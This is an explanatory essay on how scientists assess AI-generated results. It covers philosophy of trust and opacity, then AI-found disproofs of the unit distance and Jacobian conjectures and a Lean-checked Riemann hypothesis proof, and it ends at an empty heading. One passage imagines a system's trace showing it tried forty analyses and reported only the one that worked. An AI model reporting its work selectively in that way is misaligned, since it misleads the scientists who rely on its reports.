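# How independent scientific communities evaluate claims made by AI systems

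## What it takes for a scientific community to criticise a claim

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, predicted protein structures, hypotheses about disease and complete research papers. An AI-generated claim is a scientific conclusion whose content or supporting argument comes mainly from such a system. The company or laboratory that built the system, called the developer here, usually announces the result. Other scientists must decide whether to accept it, but they often cannot run the model, and sometimes they cannot follow the reasoning even when they have all of it. How well they can judge the claim depends heavily on what the developer shares. Philosophers have studied similar problems since the 1980s, first in large teams of physicists and then in computer simulations, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from that work.

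An AI-generated claim can reach the public with or without the material a critic needs to check it. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin, searching by computer, found four that do it: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. A reader can confirm this with a pencil, without knowing which computer they used, whether their program had bugs or whether they were honest. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) imagined an authority on cancer research who tells him that the drug laetrile does not cure cancer, but does not show him the studies. Hardwig can ask about the speaker's reputation, but he cannot find a fault in an argument he has not seen, so he can only believe the claim or disbelieve it.

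### Longino's four norms

In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino described what a community needs for criticism to be effective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), her reasoning starts from a gap between data and theory. Statements of data and hypotheses use different terms, so logic alone does not lead from one to the other. Background assumptions bridge the gap, but tracing the support for them eventually leads to some that have no evidence behind them. An individual scientist may not notice that she holds these assumptions. Longino argues that only criticism from other people, including people who do not share the assumptions, can then protect against arbitrary preference. Peer review is one way of organising such criticism, but she holds that it counts towards objectivity only under certain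 conditions. Rolin (2021) lists these as publicly recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards and tempered equality of intellectual authority, and treats them as norms for whole communities, whereas other ideals of good science apply to individual researchers.

A venue is a place, such as a journal or a conference, where the relevant people will see a criticism. A developer that announces a result on its own website provides no venue, so critics have to find one elsewhere. AI systems also strain venues because they can write papers much faster than referees can read them. Even a good venue is of limited use to critics who have nothing to examine. The encyclopedia entry discusses a 2013 review of research on peer review by Carole Lee and colleagues, who for this reason wanted editors to press authors much harder for their raw data.

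Uptake is a community's practice of changing or defending its claims in response to criticism. Longino looks for it in how beliefs across the community change over time in response to arguments. Human scientists often do this badly. John Ioannidis and collaborators showed that contradicted results persist in the literature, and it took twelve years to debunk Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. When an AI generates a claim, it may be unclear who should answer critics. The model has no reputation to protect and normally takes no part in the later debate. By the time a criticism appears, the developer may have moved to a newer model and may reply that the fault is gone, which leaves the original claim neither defended nor withdrawn.

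Public standards let a critic say exactly what is wrong with a claim, in terms that its defenders also accept. Problems arise when a developer chooses the test by which it declares success, or when a field has not yet settled its standards. For example, a field may not have decided whether a proof that a computer has checked but nobody understands is enough, or how much human help is compatible with saying that the AI made the discovery. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's account reduces objectivity to agreement on standards that depend on context. If so, a community could relax its standards because AI results are convenient, agree publicly on the relaxed version, and still count as objective. This seems a serious problem for Longino's norms as a theory of objectivity, but less serious if they are used only as a list of what has to be in place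 before anybody can find a fault and get others to act on it.

Tempered equality of intellectual authority is probably Longino's most controversial proposal. Any perspective has, at the outset, the capacity to contribute to the discussion, but participants lose their equal standing if they will not respond to criticism. Unequal access to computing power makes this equality hard to achieve. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*, point out that even in rich countries, often only the most powerful companies and a handful of prestigious institutions have the resources to develop large models. They cite a classification by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues in which all low-income countries are "compute deserts", with no public cloud computing particularly suited to AI. A chemist in one of those countries may have as good an objection as anyone in California but no means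 of running the test that would support it. A developer that ignores its critics ought to lose standing under Longino's proposal, but it still keeps its chips, its model and most of its audience.

### How a result is found and how it is justified

Since Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s, philosophers of science have separated the context of discovery, meaning how someone came upon an idea, from the context of justification, meaning the reasons for thinking it true. A hunch, a dream or a blind search can lead to a correct result. Lander and Parkin's computer search belongs to the context of discovery. Their result is justified by adding four fifth powers, and that justification would be just as good if they had guessed the numbers.

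For many results that come out of computers, the process that found the result is also the main reason for believing it. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses the example of a climate simulation that yields an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. A scientist takes that figure seriously because the program solved its equations about correctly and the equations fit the climate well enough. Without the computation, nothing supports the figure. A protein structure predicted by a neural network is in much the same position until somebody determines the structure by experiment. It therefore helps to ask early on whether the argument for an AI-generated claim would still stand without the model. If it would, critics can largely ignore the model, but otherwise they have to assess the model as well.

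Even a self-contained justification can serve more than one purpose. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) distinguishes a proof's convincing role from its role as a repository of mathematical knowledge. A proof might convince people but teach them very little. The paper also observes that mathematicians often lack access to a theorem's proof and have to form a view about the theorem on other grounds.

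### Taking a colleague's word

That situation is ordinary in science. According to Hardwig, scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". His main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the accelerator, and that around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. The experimentalists could not have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

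In Hardwig's account of such cases, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition. He argues that B's belief can then be rational, even though B's reasons for thinking that A knows what she is talking about add no evidence for the proposition. He adds that chains of this kind can be long but must end with somebody who has the evidence. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that opaque AI systems break such chains, because no accountable person at the end understands how the result came about.

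Hardwig (1991) wrote that a scientific community "has no alternative to trust". Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, finds the argument for this unclear. If one researcher, A, has good reasons to think that another, B, has done the work properly, then a chain of justified beliefs connects them and trust hardly comes into it. Trust matters when A lacks sufficient evidence that B did the work and has no sign that B did not. Kappel suggests that believing B can still give A knowledge, provided that A's readiness to believe is discriminating and gives way when signs of trouble appear. Colleagues in neighbouring offices can meet this condition fairly easily, but it is harder to meet when only people who work for the developer are in a position to see those signs.

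### Epistemic opacity

The later debate about opacity starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is right. The same proof can be opaque to a first-year student but transparent to her teacher, and it can become transparent to the student three years later. A trade secret can also make a system opaque to outsiders until it is disclosed. Humphreys calls a process "essentially opaque" to someone who, given the kind of being they are, could never know all of its relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex. A review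 of his earlier book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions another source of opacity, which is that sometimes no explicit algorithm links the inputs to the outputs. This is closer to the usual complaint about neural networks, that all their arithmetic can be inspected without revealing a readable rule.

Beisbart objects that "epistemically relevant elements" is unclear. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know something about every one of them, so it is not opaque. Nobody could know all of its single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a repair. As Beisbart reads it, a process of justification is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. They took the idea from Thomas Tymoczko's discussion of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough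 to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, far too many for a person to work through in a reasonable time. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, based on how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise.

Which steps behind an AI-generated claim a critic needs to know depends on what other information the critic has. A critic can check Lander and Parkin's counterexample to Euler's conjecture from its five numbers alone, without knowing how their program found them.

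### What a developer can offer a critic

The strongest evidence a critic can offer is a certificate, an object that lets others check a claim without knowing how anyone found it. Counterexamples are certificates, and so are formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which a computer can check step by step. A certificate can settle only the exact statement it certifies, which may not be the one people cared about, and certificates are rarely available outside mathematics.

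With the data and methods, other people can repeat the work. If they get the same result, it probably does not depend on one laboratory's carelessness or luck. But they will usually repeat any flaw in the method too, so agreement does not show that the method measures what its users think it measures.

A developer may also supply an explanation of the result, or a trace of the system's work, which includes its reasoning text, code, tool calls and failed runs. Either can show a critic where to look. For example, a trace might reveal that the system tried forty analyses and reported only the one that worked. Neither establishes the result by itself, and an explanation may misrepresent how the system reached it. Koskinen notes that when developers build a simpler model afterwards to explain an opaque one, nothing guarantees that the simpler model represents how the opaque one reached its conclusion.

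Finally, a community can consider a system's track record on blind tests, in which the organisers withhold the answers from those who make the predictions. If a system gets 95% of such cases right, scientists have some reason to rely on it in similar cases. But about fifty of every thousand new predictions can be expected to be wrong, and the record does not identify them. It also gives little guidance about cases unlike the tested ones. Koskinen describes a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers report a toaster almost regardless of what else was in the picture. A good score on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness. In Hardwig's terms, a track record is a reason to think that the source is reliable, like a physicist's good reputation, whereas a certificate is evidence for the claim itself.

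### Independence from interests, tools and errors

An independent critic can find and publish a fault without the developer's permission, and the critic's errors do not share a source with the developer's. People who call a check independent may mean that the checker does not share the developer's interests, does not rely on its tools, or does not repeat its errors. A checker can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a rival company has a motive to find faults but may have trained its own model on largely the same data, and a retired professor with no stake in the outcome may still need the developer's server to run any tests.

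The most familiar worry is that people's interests will bias the claims they make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the pharmaceutical industry, where companies have withheld or distorted results. Hardwig points out that a layman who has to take an expert's word has good reason to ask what the expert stands to gain. He thinks bias matters less among peers, because they can test the arguments, and biased colleagues "will be found out". So the less a developer discloses, the more weight outsiders should give to its financial interests.

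Dependence on tools gives the developer a different kind of influence. If critics can reach a model only through the developer's service, the developer can limit their queries, change the model between the claim and the test, or close the service. Even with generous access, critics may be unable to see what the developer's tool leaves out because, as Mussgnug and colleagues argue, scientists who adopt these systems inherit the assumptions built into them.

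A shared error is a mistake that two checkers make together because of a common cause, such as the same training data. It can occur even when both checkers act in good faith and have unrestricted access. The probability that both miss a fault is the probability that the first misses it multiplied by the probability that the second misses it given that the first has. Suppose each misses one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one fault in a hundred. If the second misses six in ten of the faults that the first missed, both will miss six in a hundred. If they always miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing.

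People can make the same error without using the same software. Kevin Zollman modelled scientific communities as networks and found that when every member hears from every other, there is a real chance that all of them settle on the wrong hypothesis. Communities with fewer links are slower but more often right. Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner later showed that this effect depends on the model's settings and almost disappears in larger networks or when one hypothesis is much better than the other.

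## Two disproofs that mathematicians could read: unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Nine mathematicians from outside the company published a companion paper about the proof, but OpenAI had approached them, so their independence is open to question. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. He had found the counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anyone who remembers some calculus can check it, so it hardly needed reviewers.

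### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid can do better. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so sixteen different steps on the grid have length √65, counting reflections and swaps. Shrinking the grid by that factor gives every point well inside it sixteen neighbours at distance one, for about 8n pairs in total. Numbers with more such representations do better still, and Erdős's grids reach n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper bound of a constant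 times n^(4/3). Nobody has since lowered that exponent, so the known upper bound did not rule out a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* disproves Erdős's conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many n for which n points can have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The proof gives no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reported in its announcement that Will Sawin of Princeton had shown that 0.014 works. The gain is small in practice, since n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, but the conjecture ruled out a gain of any fixed positive power of n.

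The construction applies Erdős's idea to different numbers. Grid points are complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. The proof replaces them with numbers from larger systems called number fields, and lets the degree f of the field (roughly, its size as an extension of the ordinary fractions) grow without limit. It fixes t ordinary primes, each of which splits in every one of these fields into f pairs of mirror-image factors. Taking one factor from every pair gives 2^(tf) combinations. These fall into at most H^f classes for some constant H, so at least one class contains at least (2^t/H)^f of them. Any two combinations in the same class differ by a number in the field, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of absolute value 1. Adding such a number to a point moves it by one unit.

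If 2^t is larger than H, the number of unit steps grows exponentially with f. The points come from a lattice, a regular array, in f complex dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points that lie inside a bounded window and projects them onto one complex coordinate, which is a flat plane. The number of points also grows at most exponentially with f, so the average number of unit neighbours per point is at least a fixed power of the number of points, and δ comes from that power. The proof must also show that suitable fields exist, with H fixed as f grows. For this it uses a theory that goes back to Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, which number theorists knew well but had not connected with this problem.

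Sawin told Gizmodo, in *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, that none of the early papers on the result contains an example for a particular n. A sceptic therefore can't check the result by counting distances in a set of points, and has to follow the argument.

### What the nine mathematicians did

Few people had read the argument before it reached outside mathematicians. According to OpenAI's paper, the model received an AI-written problem statement, and an AI grading pipeline rated its answer correct with high confidence. OpenAI's own researchers studied the answer carefully only after this grading. After some AI-assisted checking and rewriting, they sent a draft to outside experts. The grading pipeline was probably the least independent of these checks, since an AI grader may well share training data with the model it grades and miss the same errors.

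Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction. In the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), Litt writes that he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, first heard of the result on a Zoom call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, and writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across the problem, whereas Noga Alon had heard Erdős lecture on it many times. The paper's nine signatures therefore shouldn't be counted as nine separate checks of every line. The number theorists were best placed to judge the number fields used in the proof, and Alon and Thomas Bloom could say how much the problem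 mattered.

All nine could read the complete argument, and OpenAI's paper reproduces the model's final answer word for word. However, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's train of thought.

The nine then rewrote the proof. The model used towers of fields whose symmetry groups have a power of 3 as their size. The companion paper uses powers of 2 instead, which slightly simplifies the notation. The model also used a large set of fixed primes, which required balancing their number carefully against the growth of H. Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if one takes high powers of its factors, and the companion paper's worked example uses the prime 101. The new proof takes a few pages and can be followed by a reader with a semester or two of graduate number theory. It also gives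 an explicit exponent, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

Bloom says that the original proof was completely valid, so the rewriting did not correct an error. It still makes the theorem safer, because the new proof produces its fields by a partly different route, and a mistake in the model's handling of that step would no longer leave the theorem unproved. Both versions rest on the same theory and the same geometric idea. In a separate paper, Sawin changed almost every step to get a reasonable value for δ. People whom OpenAI had not recruited also examined and improved the argument. According to the online table *Erdős unit distance exponent*, by 25 May, five days after the announcement, contributors to mathematics forums had posted arguments for exponents up to about 1.036, some of them worked out partly with ChatGPT.

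The nine also tried to explain why nobody had found the construction earlier. Sawin points out that the natural approach is to fix a field and let the window grow, but every field then gives Erdős's old bound, so there seemed to be no reason to try a different one. The gain appears only if the window stays fixed while the degree grows. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked briefly for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He also considered letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. Most people who worked on the problem had been trying to prove Erdős right.

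They disagree somewhat about how deep the ideas are. Shankar calls the proof extremely ingenious. Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, although she adds that without the proof they would have had no reason to look. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. His first hint for this proof is to look for a counterexample. He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's theorem on the related problem of distinct distances. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" when he asks whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, because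 the proof shows how much number theory can contribute but brings no new geometric tools.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers to several numbers by polynomial formulas. For instance, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). If a map's Jacobian determinant, which is computed from its partial derivatives, is not zero at a point, the map is one-to-one near that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant must have a polynomial inverse. If so, such a map would be one-to-one everywhere, not only near each point, so it could never send two different points to the same place.

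Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to three outputs:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the last two points in the table, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the rest of the check is arithmetic with fractions.

| Point (x, y, z) | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
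| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The determinant takes slightly more work, but a substitution avoids multiplying out all nine partial derivatives. Let u = 1 + xy, p = F₁ and s = x/u. Then F₂ = y + 3ps and F₃ = 2s − s²y − ps³. The map now splits into two steps, from (x, y, z) to (s, y, p) and from (s, y, p) to the outputs, and its determinant is the product of theirs. The first step has determinant (1/u²) × u³ = u. The second has determinant −3ps² − (2 − 2sy − 3ps²) = −2(1 − sy), which equals −2/u because 1 − sy = 1/u. The product is −2. The substitution fails where u is zero, but the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 everywhere else, it must equal −2 there too. Since the determinant is a nonzero constant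 and the map has no inverse, the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

The Jacobian conjecture is also false in every higher dimension because, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out, one can add variables and leave them unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open.

The map was much harder to find than to check. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a rough count. The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18, and some 1,300 of its coefficients have to vanish. The three polynomials in the map have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Someone who already has the map can check the determinant by differentiating.

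The checking was correspondingly quick. Alpöge posted the map on X on 19 July. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that when he woke up the next morning, somebody had already checked it in the proof language Lean. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes another check, dated 20 July, in a different proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. The two programs are unlikely to share a bug, and neither check used anything from Anthropic except the formulas.

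### Why mathematicians wanted more than the formulas

Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check that the map is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Buzzard described understanding a result as making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. The table and the determinant do not help much with that, because they show that this map works but not why such a map should exist or where to look for others.

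Tao's post of 21 July supplies much of the missing explanation. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L, so three different pairs (L, Q) have the same product. Tao then requires the resultant of L and Q, which is zero only when they share a root, to equal 1. This keeps the root of L separate from the roots of Q, so after a small change to the pair one can still tell which root of the product belongs to L. Multiplication is then one-to-one near any given pair but three-to-one overall, as a counterexample requires.

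The pairs (L, Q) form a four-dimensional space of the wrong shape, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice. A polynomial change of coordinates turns one kind of slice into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the resulting map is Alpöge's, up to trivial changes of variable. The cubic also appears in the substitution used above. The values of s that lead to the output (−1/4, 0, 0) are the solutions of −s³/2 + 2s = 0, which are 0, 2 and −2, one for each point in the table.

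Tao can verify by calculation that the slice has the right shape, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits Andy Jiang with a geometric account, also found using AI, one day after the announcement, and gives a criterion for when the slice has the right shape. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, builds on David Speyer's description of the map in terms of the tangent lines of a plane curve, and constructs new examples in which a typical output comes from arbitrarily many points. These explanations have led to new mathematics, which the formulas alone probably would not have done.

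Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to see how someone could have found the map without AI. A former student, Stefan Maubach, had remarked to him that the third output, F₃, is a "fake coordinate", meaning that it cannot be an output of any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse. Van den Essen found this obvious, because F₃ is a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and no output of such a map can factorise. So F₃ alone shows that the map has no polynomial inverse. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) starts from a similar product and makes the simplest choice at each step. He solves for the unknown coefficients by elementary algebra and arrives at essentially the same map. He already knew the answer, so his reconstruction does not show that people had overlooked an easy route. But it gives others a method,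 and a good undergraduate could follow every step.

The unit distance proof needed specialists to check it, but once they had read it they also knew most of the reasons why it works. The Jacobian map could be checked in minutes, and other people explained later why it works. *Why do we believe theorems?* distinguished a proof's power to convince from the knowledge it stores, and the Jacobian map was very convincing but stored very little knowledge. Expert reading is also much harder to scale up. Victor Wang, one of the nine, writes that checking the unit distance proof went fairly smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Finding nine willing experts for each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that October would certainly have been too much to ask.

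### Whether recruited reviewers are independent

OpenAI contacted its reviewers privately, gave them a draft that its staff had already reworked, and quoted their praise in its announcement. A company that chooses its own reviewers can choose people who are likely to be impressed, and people who get early access to a famous result have some reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI also had money at stake. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, noted in *About that Erdős problem* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. He complained that the nine had said next to nothing about the political questions that AI raises, but he did not dispute the proof.

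On the other side, the companion paper's acknowledgements list research councils and private foundations as funders, but not OpenAI. Scientific American reported that the nine wrote their comments without the company's direct involvement. Wood complained in hers that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, and she told the magazine that this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew that work. She also warned that the announcement does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. When Sawin wrote a competing, stronger paper, he told OpenAI about it and the company raised no concerns. It is harder to say what would have happened if a reviewer had found a fatal error before the announcement, because nobody found one.

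Whether the nine count as independent seems to depend on which claim they were judging. They were probably independent judges of whether the theorem is true, but that is hardly a matter of opinion, because the proof has been public since 20 May and checking it doesn't require access to OpenAI's model.

 Anyone who distrusts the nine can ask another number theorist to read it.

The reviewers had to rely on OpenAI, however, for the claim that the model solved the problem autonomously. Sawin said that outsiders do not know how much computing power the company used, how many problems it tried or how it set the system up. OpenAI published its models' success rates on this problem at different levels of computing, but it measured them itself. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides some outside evidence. It describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access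 and, after 15 rounds of exploration, produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This makes it more believable that a model could find the idea without human help, although it cannot confirm what happened inside OpenAI.

The same limit applies to the Jacobian result, which had no recruited reviewers. The formulas prove that the conjecture is false whoever found them, but van den Essen remarks that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of Claude Fable 5. Other people have to rely on an Anthropic employee's account of how the mathematician and the model divided the work.

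## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machines before anyone understood it

Four months after his Jacobian counterexample, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The counterexample consisted of three formulas, but the new proof was about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, with no written version for people to read. The maintainers of Lean and its library still certified it as correct the next day.

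The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. When the real part of s is above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the function extends to every other complex number except s = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. A proof turns those results into theorems, even if nobody can follow it.

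### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who has written a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, gives the archive's size as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). According to Maier, volunteers who unpacked it counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The archive ends in five theorems. Two are versions of the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three are similar statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

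The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. In it, Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea. He also wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post, but three days later he said on X that this figure was a "joke". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day.

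Outsiders had reasons to be careful. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. This announcement also came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, although Alpöge says the cynical reading of the timing is false. But the complete proof was public, and other people could check it on their own computers, so they didn't have to take his word or Anthropic's.

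### How Lean checks a proof

Programmers give every piece of data a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer rejects a program that tries to divide a number by text. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type. Suppose f is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A. Applying f to a gives a proof of B, but applying f to a proof of something else gives a type error. A long proof consists of many such steps nested inside one another.

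The kernel is the small program that checks that every piece of a finished term has the type its place requires. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof. Lean users also have tactics, programs that look for proof steps automatically. A faulty tactic may build a bad term, but a sound kernel will reject it.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, which cover when two statements count as equal, how to treat equivalent objects as one object, and how to choose an element from a nonempty collection. A single command lists all the axioms behind a theorem. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but the command then reports an extra axiom. A critic can therefore check 17 million lines for hidden assumptions without reading them.

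*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) lists three broad ways such a release can still fail: the formal statement may not be the intended one, the code may have bypassed the kernel, or the kernel or the software around it may have a defect. Kevin Buzzard had raised much the same issues on his blog Xena eight days before the release. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI.

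### Does the formal statement say what is meant?

Buzzard's first example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, though most readers would probably miss the error. Lean compiles the statement because it is well formed, but any attempted proof of it would fail to compile.

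A mistake like this tends to come to light because nobody can prove the result. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it may have a valid proof. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, could contain such a mistake. According to the theorem, every one of these groups either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. Its statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. In his Xena post, Buzzard says he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

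In his view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is better evidence against some mistakes than others. If the definitions left out a sporadic group, the theorem would be false and Axiom could hardly have proved it. But definitions that let in groups that do not belong would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. The proof would not reveal that mistake, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

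The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to check in this respect, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a one-line definition of it: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time to show what each excludes.

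The clause about −2(n + 1) excludes the trivial zeros. Since n can be zero, the excluded values are −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without this clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample.

The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean also defines 1/0 as 0, and as a result Mathlib's ζ(1) is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, he had left out the clause about s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the omission. If the artificial value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Because the value is not 0, the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

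The line could still mislead readers if Mathlib defined the zeta function incorrectly. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they built the theory and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions were badly wrong. They did this more than ten months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody can have shaped the statement to fit his proof.

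The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release and needed a fresh reading. A reader has only about twenty lines to check for all five theorems, but small details in them matter. For example, the statement about all Dirichlet L-functions covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that some of these functions have a column of genuine zeros with real part exactly 0, so writing "at least 0" would have made the statement false.

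### Does the code compile?

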